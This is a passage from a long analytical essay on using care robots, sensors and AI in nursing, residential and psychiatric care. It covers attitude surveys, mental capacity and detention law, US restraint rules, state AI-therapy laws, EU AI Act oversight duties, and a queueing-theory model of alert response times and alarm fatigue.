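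A much larger study surveyed 3,800 Finnish nurses, physiotherapists and other care staff in autumn 2016, sampling them at random from two trade unions. *Finnish healthcare professionals' attitudes towards robots* (Turja, Van Aerschot and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 90% of Finnish nurses belong to a union, so the sample should represent the profession fairly well. Only 12% of respondents had ever used a robot, so most were judging machines they had to imagine.

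*Robots and Human Touch in Care* (Parviainen, Turja and Van Aerschot, 2018) used the same survey to compare autonomous robots with robots operated remotely by a professional. Respondents scored each use from 1 to 10, with higher scores for uses they found more acceptable.

| Help from a robot with | Autonomous robot | Remotely operated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bathing and dressing | 3.85 | 4.41 |
| Using the toilet | 3.93 | 4.57 |
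| Physiotherapy | 4.59 | 5.19 |
| Moving around the home | 5.40 | 6.24 |

Care workers preferred a human operator for every task in the table, but they gave bathing and toileting low scores even with one. *Robots in social care*, a Social Europe article arguing for human carers, reports that acceptance in the survey was lowest for tasks involving touch. That is broadly right for bathing and toileting but leaves out an important exception, moving patients, where staff welcomed robots' help. This finding led Turja and colleagues to reject their hypothesis that staff would accept robots for work away from the patient and resist them for direct care. Respondents seem to have wanted relief from the heavy work while staying with the patient themselves.

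On another ten-point scale, which measured how comfortable respondents would be with a robot assisting them, head nurses and other managers averaged 7.42, while practical nurses, who do most of the hands-on work, averaged 6.26. A provider that consults only its managers will therefore tend to overestimate how welcome the robot is.

*Positive Turn in Elder-Care Workers' Views Toward Telecare Robots* reports that attitudes had softened by 2020, when the researchers repeated the survey with 238 of the original respondents. In Tampere University's *Care robotics helps does not replace human being*, Turja suggested that care workers had realised that robots don't substitute for human care. If she is right, their approval may not extend to robots that do replace a human carer.

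*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, covers 298 people with experience of healthcare work in the United States, Mexico and Chile. Participants watched videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, take vital signs and help people walk. Average overall ratings ranged from about 5.5 to 6.6 out of 7. Participants expected the bed-transfer robot to be slightly less useful than the ones that deliver supplies or take vital signs. One pointed out that staff would still have to watch the robot while it moved the patient, so it might not save any time. In all three countries, many participants doubted that robots were suitable for psychiatric wards or for children, because these patients might not understand what the robot was and might be frightened of it.

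Neither the Finnish survey nor the 2026 comparison included the people who would receive the care, and staff can misjudge what those people want. *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities*, a systematic review, mentions two studies that included both residents and staff. In both studies, the residents were more positive about robots than the staff were.

Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues (2023), in *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*, found something similar in an online experiment with 1,273 Americans. Each participant imagined living in a nursing home under the care of either a human or a robot, then rated from 0 to 6 how comfortable they would feel. The average was 4.39 with the human and 3.71 with the robot. But among the 114 participants who said they already needed nursing care, the researchers found no significant difference. Only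 about 57 of them imagined each kind of carer, which is too few to show that they had no preference. Each participant also read about only one carer, so nobody chose between the two. Still, the result is a good reason not to let healthy people answer for those who need care.

### When the point is that nobody sees

One older woman in the Swiss interviews would rather have a robot bathe her than the many carers who do it now. She was uncomfortable that so many people saw her so vulnerable. A relative said that shame about washing can last into advanced dementia, and that her mother-in-law would not shower when the male apprentice came. Mihailov and Wangmo also cite an older person who would prefer a robot's help with dressing to being naked in front of a nurse, and another who liked the idea of controlling when the spoon arrives.

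The American experiment supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Participants on average felt more comfortable with a human than with a robot, but the gap was smaller for help with washing (0.56 points) than for being brought a drink (0.78 points). Schönmann and colleagues had expected people to mind the robot more when it helped them wash. Participants rated both carers lower for the wash than for the drink, and the human's rating fell further, from 4.84 to 3.93, than the robot's, from 4.06 to 3.37.

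Bathing and toileting are therefore among the tasks that Finnish care workers were least willing to give to robots, and also the ones for which some recipients least want a carer present. These recipients still value human contact, and the woman in the Swiss study may enjoy talking to her carers when she is dressed.

But a supervised machine may not give her what she wants. If an overseer watches the bath on camera in case she slips, a stranger at a desk sees her instead of a carer in the room, and the video may be recorded. She would have more privacy with a pressure sensor and a carer outside the door. The home should also ask what exactly bothers her. Her complaint was about the number of carers, so one regular carer might suit her as well as a robot would, and the home should offer her that option too.

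### When someone cannot make the choice

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out what to do when an adult may be unable to decide for herself. Staff begin by presuming that she can, and give her whatever practical help she needs. They assess her capacity to make a particular decision at a particular time. Compassion in Dying's *Making decisions in someone's best interests* gives the example of someone with advanced dementia who can choose what to eat that day but can't decide whether to refuse resuscitation. To decide about a night sensor, a person needs to understand that nobody will look in unless it raises an alert, remember this long enough to weigh it up, and communicate her choice. She doesn't need to know how the software works. An unwise choice does not in itself show that she lacks capacity.

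If she can't decide even with help, staff have to find out who can lawfully decide for her. She may have appointed an attorney for health and welfare while she had capacity, or the Court of Protection may have appointed a deputy. Otherwise, according to Medical Protection's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2020), the decision usually falls to the person who looks after her day to day or the professional responsible for the treatment. Being a relative doesn't in itself give someone this power under the Act, although the decision-maker should normally consult the family. In *Exploring perceptions toward home care robots for older people*, however, 76.4% of respondents in Ireland, 83.1% in Finland and 93.7% in Japan thought that relatives who know the user well should decide about a home-care robot if the user can't.

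Whoever decides for her must act in her best interests. They must involve her as far as possible and consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, including anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity. They can't base the decision on her age or diagnosis alone. The checklist in MPS Society's *The Mental Capacity Act 2005 best interests* also includes waiting, if she may regain capacity, and looking for the least restrictive option. In a care home, the decision-maker may be a manager who would save a night shift by installing the sensor, but that saving is not in itself a benefit to the resident. If her family disputes the decision, the Court of Protection can settle it.

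On 2 June 2026, the UK Supreme Court changed the test for when care arrangements deprive someone of their liberty. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Overhauls Deprivation Of Liberty Test In Landmark Judgment* explains that a person who lacks capacity to decide about her care may now give valid consent to confinement by showing that she is content with it. According to the English care regulator's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty*, this new definition of valid consent does not apply to consent to care and treatment. Providers therefore cannot use the judgment as a reason to skip this procedure or to treat a resident's smile at a device as agreement to it.

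Even for confinement, a person's contentment may not be enough to show consent. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* describes an early case in which a judge accepted that a young man with severe learning disabilities could express preferences, but was not satisfied that he understood his living arrangements well enough to consent to them. The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards…for disabled people’* reports that Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society fear the Supreme Court's judgment will leave many disabled people without independent reviews and advocates. If so, fewer residents under constant electronic monitoring will have an outsider ask them whether they mind it.

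### Yes in the afternoon, no at night

Suppose Joan, a care home resident with dementia, has a talking device by her bed that reminds her to drink and calls staff if she gets up at night. The home wants it to replace the carer who looks in every two hours. In the afternoon, Joan can explain that the device fetches help if she falls, and she is glad to have it. But at two in the morning, she thinks its voice belongs to a man in her room and throws a blanket over it.

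The home should treat the day and the night as separate decisions. Joan can decide about the day herself, so the device stays. Staff should also discuss the night with her in the afternoon, when she is most able to think about it. They have to tell her that the device has frightened her, which she may not remember, and that nobody will come in at night unless it calls them. If she understands this and refuses the device at night, the carer's visits continue.

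If Joan agrees to the device in the afternoon, the home still has to decide what to do if it frightens her at two in the morning. The Act lets people refuse medical treatment in advance, but it has no matching rule that would make her afternoon agreement binding at night. If she lacks capacity when she is frightened, her attorney should decide. If she has no attorney, the decision will probably fall to the nurse or carer on duty. That person should take the afternoon agreement seriously as evidence of what Joan wants, but her present terror is also evidence. Joan will probably be able to discuss the device again the next day, so the carer only has to get her through the night. The carer can switch the device off, sit with Joan until she is calm and go back to looking in every two hours.

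This only works if somebody finds out that Joan is afraid. She hasn't fallen or left her bed, so the device may record a quiet night. During the first weeks, a carer would need to be near enough to hear her, and someone should ask her about it each morning. The home might then try a silent sensor under the mattress, which would be a new decision requiring a new conversation. It should also repeat the assessment as her dementia progresses, because in six months she may no longer be able to decide in the afternoon either.

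### When carers or relatives disagree

If Joan had capacity throughout, staff couldn't use the device in her care if she refused it, except under special legal powers such as those over some detained psychiatric patients. But her refusal wouldn't entitle her to any human help she wanted. A resident may refuse a hoist, for instance, but she can't require two carers to risk injuring their backs by lifting her by hand.

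A request for a machine is different from a refusal, because the provider remains responsible for what the machine does. Suppose a woman with capacity wants to bathe alone in an automatic bath, and her carer thinks someone should be with her. The carer should explain why. If the woman could slip under the water and the nearest help is six minutes away, the home should not offer the bath without closer help, such as a carer outside the door. If the carer worries that nobody will notice a pressure sore, she can suggest a separate skin check, which the woman may accept or refuse. If the carer worries that the woman will be lonely, the woman can judge that better than the carer can.

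Relatives may object for reasons of their own. The family carers interviewed for *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* all opposed using robots to care for their relatives, partly because they felt morally obliged to provide that care themselves. A daughter who feels this way can offer to wash her mother, but she can't insist on it, and her mother may find it more embarrassing than being washed by a stranger.

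Mihailov and Wangmo argue that less human contact is acceptable as long as a person still has enough for her well-being, but they don't say how much is enough. Someone with capacity can largely judge this for herself. A resident who lacks capacity and never complains depends on other people to notice if she has too little. She may have stopped asking for company because she no longer wants it, or because nobody came when she asked, and a carer would have to spend time with her to find out which.

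## What laws and professional rules require

The law can require a person to be involved in care even if the resident, her family and the care home all want a machine to provide it. Some rules require that person to be in the room. Others allow a video link as long as the person deals with the patient personally, or require only that someone be responsible for an automated system. The clearest rules requiring someone in the room apply when staff are detaining, restraining or locking in a patient.

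### Examining a patient before detaining him

In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 1983 allows a hospital to detain someone without a court order, usually on the recommendation of two doctors. Section 12 requires the doctors to have "personally examined" the patient. Section 11 requires the person applying for the detention to have "personally seen" the patient within the previous 14 days. The applicant is usually an approved mental health professional, often a social worker with extra training.

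During the COVID-19 pandemic, NHS England and the government published guidance that a video assessment could satisfy both phrases in some circumstances, but that only a court could settle the matter. Devon Partnership NHS Trust, a mental health provider, therefore asked the High Court to confirm this reading. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Divisional Court finds Mental Health Act assessments require physical attendance*, the trust had used video for this purpose only once. The Secretary of State agreed with the trust, so the court appointed a barrister, Jonathan Auburn, so that it would hear the opposing arguments.

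In January 2021, the court in *Devon Partnership NHS Trust v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* held that both phrases require physical attendance. The judges reasoned that courts must be particularly strict in interpreting powers to detain people without a judge's approval, and that Parliament in 1959 and 1983 would have understood a medical examination to involve a doctor in the room. Parliament had also chosen these words to stop the known abuse of doctors certifying patients without seeing them in person. Some doctors had signed blank certificates for asylum owners to fill in. In a case from 1862, a doctor admitted that his only evidence of a man's insanity was what the man's wife had told him.

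Auburn also gave clinical reasons. A psychiatrist in the room can notice shaking, self-harm scars or the smell of alcohol, and can take the patient's temperature and blood pressure to rule out a physical illness. The court rejected the idea of letting the doctor decide case by case whether video is good enough, because a doctor who lacked the cues available in the room "might wrongly conclude that physical attendance was not required".

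Suppose a doctor on a video call sees a confused man talking to people who aren't there and concludes that he is psychotic. In the room, she might have felt that he had a fever and suspected an infection. On video, she sees no reason to make the journey. The same problem can arise whenever a carer uses a camera to decide whether to see a patient in person. The problem matters less when a mistake would do little harm or another carer will see the patient soon, but neither is true of a detention that can last for six months.

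Auburn also warned that a trust could contract assessments out to doctors in other countries once the law stopped requiring a doctor in the room. He thought the possible savings for a health service short of money would be open-ended. The judges accepted that their ruling caused difficulties during a pandemic, but said it was for Parliament to weigh those difficulties against patients' liberty.

### The rule since 2021

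The Devon ruling left open whether a doctor could use video to renew a detention, because the sections on renewal use "examine" without "personally". Lane (2023), in *Derbyshire Health Care NHS Trust v Secretary of State*, held that a doctor can't. The Derbyshire ruling covers renewals of detention and of guardianship, which lets a guardian decide where a patient lives. It also covers extensions of community treatment orders, under which a patient leaves hospital but doctors can recall him.

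The Derbyshire trust argued that a clinician renewing a detention already knows the patient and so has less need to be in the room. Lane, a High Court judge, replied that the clinician may have just taken over the case or be a temporary replacement. A renewal also needs a report from only one clinician, whereas the original detention needs recommendations from two doctors, and later renewals can last for a year. Lane added that a clinician on video cannot be sure who else is in the room, and that the patient may be afraid to speak in front of others.

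The trust also argued that Parliament's words could cover new technology, much as "vehicle" now covers cars. Lane held that an old word covers a new thing only when people generally agree that it does, and he found no such agreement that a video examination is always as good as one in person. The evidence included a survey by the charity Mind of 1,914 people about mental health support by telephone or online. Some described calls that crashed or conversations that relatives might overhear. Mind's barrister acknowledged the limits of this evidence, and Lane took those limits into account.

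The trust's best argument was that some patients would be better off examined remotely, for example because going to hospital makes them worse. Lane accepted that this might be true but held that Parliament had not left the choice to doctors. The rule therefore disadvantages some patients in order to guarantee every patient an examination in person.

The court treated first community treatment orders differently because the section on making them doesn't mention an examination. According to Landmark Chambers' *High Court rules that remote engagement with a mental health patient*, the judge still refused to declare that doctors never need to see the patient in person at that stage, since the clinical circumstances may require it.

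Parliament has since passed the Mental Health Act 2025, but the parts that took effect in February 2026 do not change sections 11 or 12. They mainly concern conditional discharge and transfers to hospital from other kinds of detention. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* reports that the government has given no timetable for the rest of the Act.

Neither case was about AI, but software that assessed the patient by itself would fall even further short of the rule. Lane thought that Parliament had used "personally" to make sure that the doctor did the examination herself rather than delegate it. The doctor could still use software as long as she attended and carried out the examination herself. These rules cover only the examinations that justify compulsion. They don't determine how often a nurse must visit a patient on the ward or whether a camera can replace those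 visits.

### Restraint and seclusion in American hospitals

American rules about restraint and seclusion apply to care on the ward. eCFR's *Condition of participation* sets out the federal rule, 42 CFR 482.13(e), under which hospitals that take part in Medicare may use either measure only to protect someone's immediate physical safety. Restraint means restricting a patient's movement by holding him, using a device such as a strap, or giving him a drug for that purpose. Seclusion means confining a patient alone, against his will, in a place he is physically prevented from leaving.

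When staff restrain or seclude a patient because he is violent or is harming himself, a physician, another licensed practitioner or a specially trained nurse must see him "face-to-face within 1 hour". That person checks how the patient is reacting, assesses his medical condition and behaviour, and decides whether the restraint or seclusion needs to continue. If a nurse does this, she must consult the practitioner responsible for his care as soon as possible afterwards.

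The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, states in *Restraint and Seclusion* that a practitioner can't do this face-to-face check by telemedicine. Medicare's rule on remote physiologic monitoring, by contrast, allows the "face-to-face" visit that starts the monitoring to take place by telehealth. A provider therefore can't assume that "face-to-face" always means a clinician must be in the room.

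The rule does allow video for monitoring a patient who is both restrained and secluded. Staff must monitor him continually, either face to face or through "both video and audio equipment" while remaining "in close proximity to the patient". Requiring sound makes sense because a restrained patient may be calling for help or struggling to breathe while he looks still on camera. Because staff must be close, the hospital can't leave the monitoring to a control room in another city.

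Suppose a hospital installs software that watches a patient who is both restrained and secluded, and alerts a nurse in the next room if he seems to be in trouble. This probably wouldn't satisfy the federal rule, even though the nurse is close, because trained staff have to do the monitoring and nobody would be doing it between alerts. If the nurse watched and listened throughout, the software could serve as an extra safeguard. If a patient is only restrained or only secluded, the rule lets hospital policy set how often staff check.

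A stricter rule covers residential psychiatric facilities for people under 21. While a resident is in seclusion, trained clinical staff must be in the room or immediately outside it. eCFR's *Monitoring of the resident in and immediately after seclusion* states, "Video monitoring does not meet this requirement." A hospital nurse can therefore use a nearby monitor to watch a restrained patient who is alone in a room, but a residential facility must keep staff in or immediately outside the room even if the secluded teenager is unrestrained. The requirement depends on the type of institution and not only on the danger to the patient. The hospital rule's text as of July 2026 lists its latest amendment as September 2019.

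### Human therapists, in person or on screen

The law sometimes allows a person to supervise care remotely. Medicare, for example, now lets a physician provide direct supervision by live video, though the worker being supervised is with the patient. A few American states have dealt with a harder case, in which software talks to the patient directly.

Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. Under the Act, no person or company may provide or advertise therapy to the public in Illinois, including over the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for some supporting tasks, such as keeping notes, as long as she remains fully responsible for what the AI does. If the software works from a recording or transcript of a session, the client must first receive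 a written explanation and give consent.

The Act also forbids therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or mental states, or "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". A therapist can let AI draft a treatment plan if she reviews and approves it. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

These rules treat the forms of oversight differently. AI can draft a treatment plan if the therapist approves it before it is used. But she can't let a chatbot run the session, even if she watches live or waits for an alert. It is less clear whether she could send a client messages that AI had drafted and she had checked one by one. She might argue that the communication was hers, while a regulator might reply that the client was conversing with the software.

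The Act doesn't require the therapist to be in the room, so she can conduct the session by video. This makes sense if therapy needs a person for their understanding, judgement and responsibility, though some clients may do better in person.

One objection to the Act is that it may leave people with less supervision. It exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A man who can't find a therapist may therefore turn to a general chatbot that makes no such claim and has no clinician overseeing it. An Illinois clinic could not offer him a therapy chatbot that a clinician watched live. A defender of the Act could reply that people trust something more when it is called therapy, which gives the state good reason to reserve the word for licensed humans. The ban would protect the clinic's patients if its chatbot was dangerous, but would leave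 them worse off if the chatbot was safe and they used an unsupervised one instead.

Nevada passed a similar law, Assembly Bill 406, in 2025. It forbids companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental or behavioural health care, and it bars licensed providers from using AI in direct patient care. As in Illinois, providers can still use AI for administrative work.

Utah's House Bill 452, also from 2025, instead allows mental health chatbots but requires suppliers to tell users that they are talking to AI. It also restricts the sale of users' data and the use of their conversations for advertising. Two California laws have been in force since January 2026. Senate Bill 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company. Operators must disclose that the companion is artificial where a user could reasonably be misled, and must have a procedure for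 users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Assembly Bill 489 forbids developers from suggesting that their AI's advice comes from a licensed health professional.

Under the Utah and California laws, a user may know that no human is listening, but the company doesn't have to provide one. If a user writes at night that he wants to die, a referral to a crisis line may connect him to a person, but only if he calls. A company can comply with California's companion law without any staff reading his message that night.

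### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the AI system rather than the caring task. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use". The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without adequate checking. She must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and stop the system safely.

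Article 14 mainly binds the provider, usually the company that develops the system. Article 26 binds the deployer, such as a hospital or care home, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A care home does not comply if it names as overseer a night carer who can't work the controls or has no authority to stop the system.

Care systems can count as high-risk in two main ways. The first covers AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale. This typically includes software that sets the rate of a drug pump or monitors a patient's breathing to warn of danger. The second covers uses listed in Annex III to the Act, including AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency and AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services.

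A product's legal category depends largely on what the manufacturer says it is for. A chatbot sold to treat depression will probably count as a medical device and as high-risk, while similar software sold as a companion may count as neither. A bedroom sensor that measures breathing for clinical use is more likely to be high-risk than one that only reports that someone has left the bed. A care home could use either sensor to justify dropping the hourly check, so the legal category does not always match the risk to the resident.

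Article 14 does not yet apply to any of these systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the EU postponed the duties on high-risk AI through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026. For uses listed in Annex III, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, which lists human oversight among the postponed duties. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

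Under Article 111 of the Act, a system already on the market before its deadline generally comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the cut-off for existing systems has moved along with the deadlines. A private care home that buys a suitable sensor in early 2028 might therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying. If the sensor is a medical device, medical device law will still apply, but that does not amount to a requirement that a person be able to override it.

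Even when Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, it does not require anyone to be with the patient. The Act requires oversight proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it sets no general limit on how many patients one person may oversee or how long help may take to arrive.

### Protecting time with staff on mental health wards

NHS England and England's care regulator have addressed the loss of human contact more directly. On 7 February 2025, NHS England published eight principles for technology on the mental health wards it funds, covering monitoring tools and technology that delivers or supports treatment. Under the principles, staff should seek consent from any patient who has the mental capacity to decide about a technology, and they should never apply it to everyone on a ward by default.

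Under the fifth principle of NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, wards should not use technologies "implemented specifically to reduce the time staff spend with patients", or those that may harm the relationship between staff and patients. They also should not treat technology as the answer to low staffing if that means patients need less of the staff's time. NHS England welcomes technology that frees staff from other work, but it wants providers to test whether it saves time and whether staff then spend that time with patients.

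The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care services in England, published a *Brief guide* for its inspectors on 20 August 2025. It covers only contactless monitoring on mental health wards, such as cameras that measure breathing and pulse. Under the guide, such technology "should not be used with the objective of reducing staffing numbers", and staff should be able to show that they are meeting patients' needs for in-person care safely and effectively.

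A provider can easily get around a test based on its objective, even when acting in good faith. Suppose a ward with four night staff buys cameras so that nurses don't have to wake patients to check on them. Six months later, a manager under pressure to save money notices that the nights are quiet and cuts the night staff to three. The ward didn't buy the cameras to cut staff, but patients now see less of the nurses. The CQC's demand for evidence about in-person care would help here, because it concerns what patients receive. The ward could meet that demand more convincingly if it had recorded how much time staff spent with patients before the cameras arrived.

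The National Survivor User Network (NSUN), which represents people who have experienced mental ill-health, objects that NHS England's principles are unenforceable, because trusts have no duty to follow them and face no consequences if they don't. It also complains that the principles leave patients to challenge unlawful care themselves. NSUN wants NHS England to immediately halt the use of all for-profit surveillance technology and to write binding safeguards with patients. It notes that the Lampard Inquiry, into deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex, has raised questions about the technology.

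NSUN is right that the principles create no new legal duty. Some restate duties trusts already have, such as those under the Human Rights Act and data protection law, which patients could rely on without the principles. But the advice about time with staff is not backed by such clear law. The principles also leave trusts free to buy a product even if they find little good evidence for it, though NHS England recommends caution and says a trust should run a trial with an independent evaluation before using the product widely. NHS England cites a review which found that existing research does not support surveillance technology as a way to improve safety or care or to reduce costs on these wards.

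NSUN also criticises the principles for not saying who wrote them or whether patients took part. NHS England does name two engagement projects that shaped them, a conference and a study of camera-based monitoring, but this doesn't show how much influence patients had.

The CQC guide has more force because inspectors use it. A ward doesn't break the law merely by departing from the guide, but the CQC links it to regulations that providers must obey, including those on consent, dignity, safe care and staffing. If a ward removed a nurse and patients then went without safe care, the CQC could act under those regulations. It would find it harder to act if patients were safe but had half as much conversation as before, because the staffing regulation requires enough suitably qualified staff without fixing how long they must spend with each patient.

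The government could give the advice about staff time more force by putting it into the Mental Health Act's statutory Code of Practice. The courts have held that those who exercise powers under the Act must follow the Code unless they have a cogent reason not to. A trust that departed from the advice would then have to justify itself, at least in its care of detained patients.

Neither document covers care homes or general hospitals. A care home that wants to replace Joan's two-hourly night check with a talking device still has to follow the Mental Capacity Act and the CQC's general regulations, but the specific warnings against using technology to cut staff were not written for care homes.

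### Proposals for a right to human contact

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to propose laws on robotics. In the passage on care robots, the Parliament described human contact as "one of the fundamental aspects of human care" and warned that replacing people with robots could dehumanise care. It also accepted that robots could do some care tasks and make carers' work easier. The resolution did not bind governments or care providers, and this passage did not give patients a right to refuse a robot or demand a human carer.

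Two months later, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more member countries, went further. It recommended recognising that older and disabled people should be able to choose human contact over a robot in their care. The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute, had proposed a right to meaningful human contact in a report for the Assembly. The Assembly's recommendations don't bind member countries either.

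Neither proposal has become a right that people receiving care can enforce. When the EU passed the AI Act seven years later, it required humans to oversee high-risk systems but gave patients no right to a human carer. Such a right would be hard to define, because "contact" could mean two minutes a day on video with a stranger. A right to a carer for every wash would protect residents better, but someone would have to pay for the carer, and some people would rather bathe alone. The Assembly's proposal allows for that preference by making human contact a choice, but it doesn't say who would have to provide the carer or how soon.

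The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people an enforceable right to human involvement, but for a narrower purpose. Article 22 restricts decisions made entirely by computer that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and in many such cases the person can require a human to intervene. If software alone cut a woman's home-care hours, she could probably insist that an official reconsider. The official could then restore the hours or confirm the cut without meeting her.

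## Setting the oversight: attention, staffing and response time

The EU AI Act doesn't say how many residents one person may oversee or how quickly help must arrive, so a care home has to work out both for itself. It can do so in six steps.

1. List the ways a resident could come to harm during the task, including harms the machine could cause and harms it could fail to notice.
2. Estimate how long each harm takes to become irreversible.
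3. Choose a form of oversight that brings help sooner than that.
4. Work out how many staff this takes when one of them is already busy.
5. Rehearse failures, including failures of the equipment.
6. Measure what happens to residents, and put a carer back in the room if help comes too late.

### How quickly help has to come

The times depend on the resident, so clinicians have to supply them. The times below are assumptions, used to show how the choice of oversight follows from them.

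| Harm | Assumed time until irreversible | What could be quick enough |
|---|---|---|
| Choking during a meal | 2 minutes | A carer in the room |
| Breathing that slows dangerously | 5 minutes | Response to alerts, if a carer is free and close by |
| Lying on the floor after a fall | 1 hour | Response to alerts, or frequent bedside checks |
| A pressure sore from lying in one position | Several hours | Regular visits to turn the resident |
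| Drinking too little | A day or more | Review afterwards, every morning |

One resident may face all five harms in a day, so the home will probably need several oversight arrangements for her. Live watching suits short periods of high risk, such as the first hour after a new drug. It suits a whole night less well, because people are bad at staying alert during long periods of passive monitoring. When the machine could cause harm by acting, such as by giving an extra dose, requiring approval first gives the overseer time to think.

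The home should calculate its response time to alerts by adding up the time it takes to detect a problem, decide what to do and reach the resident. If a breathing sensor takes 30 seconds to raise an alert, a carer takes 30 seconds to read it and decide to go, and the walk takes a minute, help arrives in two minutes when the carer is free. With a five-minute limit, the alert can wait at most three minutes while she finishes with someone else. A faster sensor would save at most 30 seconds, but the wait for a free carer could be much longer.

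*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and lists what each part needs. To monitor, the overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. A night carer may understand an alert and have the authority to respond, yet be unable to leave a resident who is halfway out of the bath.

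Gaube and colleagues also turned their framework into a template and tried it on four uses of AI, including automated insulin delivery and hiring. Filling it in for hiring revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave it to the other. The same thing could happen if an alert rings on two carers' handsets at once. The home should decide in advance which carer goes first and what happens if she doesn't answer.

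### Thirty rooms, with one carer or two

A home with thirty rooms can use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to estimate how long alerts will wait for a carer. All the numbers in this example are assumptions. Each room produces 0.5 alerts an hour at random times. A visit takes 3 minutes on average, including the walk. Visit times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. Carers answer alerts in the order they arrive because they can't tell which are serious.

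The thirty rooms produce 15 alerts an hour, which take 45 minutes to answer. One carer has enough time in total to answer them, but when several come close together, some will have to wait, even if she was idle earlier in the hour.

If λ = 15 alerts arrive an hour and a carer could complete μ = 20 visits an hour, alerts take up a share ρ = λ/μ = 0.75 of her time. With one carer, the mean wait is ρ/(μ − λ) = 0.75/5 = 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes. The chance of waiting longer than t hours is ρ × e^(−(μ − λ)t), so the chance of waiting longer than three minutes (0.05 hours) is 0.75 × e^(−0.25), or 58%.

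When two carers answer the same list, the chance that both are busy when an alert arrives is about 20%. The mean wait is 0.2045/(2μ − λ) hours, or about 30 seconds, and the chance of waiting over three minutes is 0.2045 × e^(−1.25), or 6%.

| | One carer | Two carers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each carer's time spent on alerts | 75% | 38% |
| Mean wait for a free carer | 9 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Alerts that wait over 3 minutes | 58% | 6% |
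| Emergencies reached within 5 minutes | 40% | 89% |

The last row also assumes that the sensor detects 95% of emergencies. With one carer, 42% of alerts wait no more than three minutes, so only 40% of emergencies (95% of 42%) are both detected and answered within that time. A vendor's claim of 95% detection could therefore be true in a home where most residents in trouble would get help too late.

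Bedside rounds would do worse by this measure. A carer who spent two minutes in each room every hour would be busy all night and would arrive within five minutes of an emergency's start only about 8% of the time. For a harm this fast, the sensor is an improvement even with one carer. But to reach 89%, the home needs two carers on duty, twice as many as the hourly round required. A home that buys the sensor to cut its night staff can't claim the safety that comes with two carers.

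The model understates waits in some respects. Many residents wake at about the same time, so alerts will bunch more at six in the morning than random arrivals would. A real emergency also takes much longer than three minutes. If it occupies the only carer for half an hour, seven or eight more alerts will arrive. She can answer only five more alerts an hour than arrive, so she will need about another hour and a half to catch up. With two carers on duty, the other can keep answering alerts, though waits will lengthen towards those of a home with one carer. The home should therefore check that its staffing is adequate with one person missing.

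The home could also try to reduce the number of alerts. If it halved them, the mean wait with one carer responding would fall from 9 minutes to less than 2, and 20% of alerts would go unanswered for over three minutes. This is worth doing as long as the sensor still detects as many emergencies, but making a sensor less sensitive to reduce false alerts will usually lose some real ones too.

### When nearly every alert is false

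Over a ten-hour night, the thirty rooms produce 150 alerts. If two real emergencies occur and the sensor detects 95% of them, on average 1.9 of the 150 alerts are real, or about 1.3%. A carer then makes 78 unnecessary visits for each necessary one.

After a few weeks of this, she will expect the next alert to be false, and she will nearly always be right. Alarm fatigue is when people respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. Suppose staff start to ignore one alert in ten, whether or not it is real. This saves them 15 visits a night, or 45 minutes of work, but the share of emergencies that get a response falls from 95% to 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. In 100 nights with 200 emergencies, the sensor misses 10 and staff ignore another 19, so the number without a response rises from 10 to 29.

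The home's figures might still improve when carers ignore some alerts. A carer working alone then has fewer visits to make, so she gets to the alerts she does answer after a mean wait of about 6 minutes instead of 9. She also reaches slightly more emergencies within five minutes, 44% instead of 40%, because the shorter queue more than makes up for the ones she ignores. Ignoring some alerts may therefore be a sensible way to cope with an impossible workload, although it leaves more residents with no response. When two carers are on duty, ignoring one alert in ten lowers the share of emergencies they reach within five minutes from 89% to 82%.

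In practice, a carer will ignore alerts from the room where the sensor goes off whenever the resident turns over, rather than ignoring alerts at random. This is reasonable while the alerts are false, but she may also ignore the alert when that resident falls.

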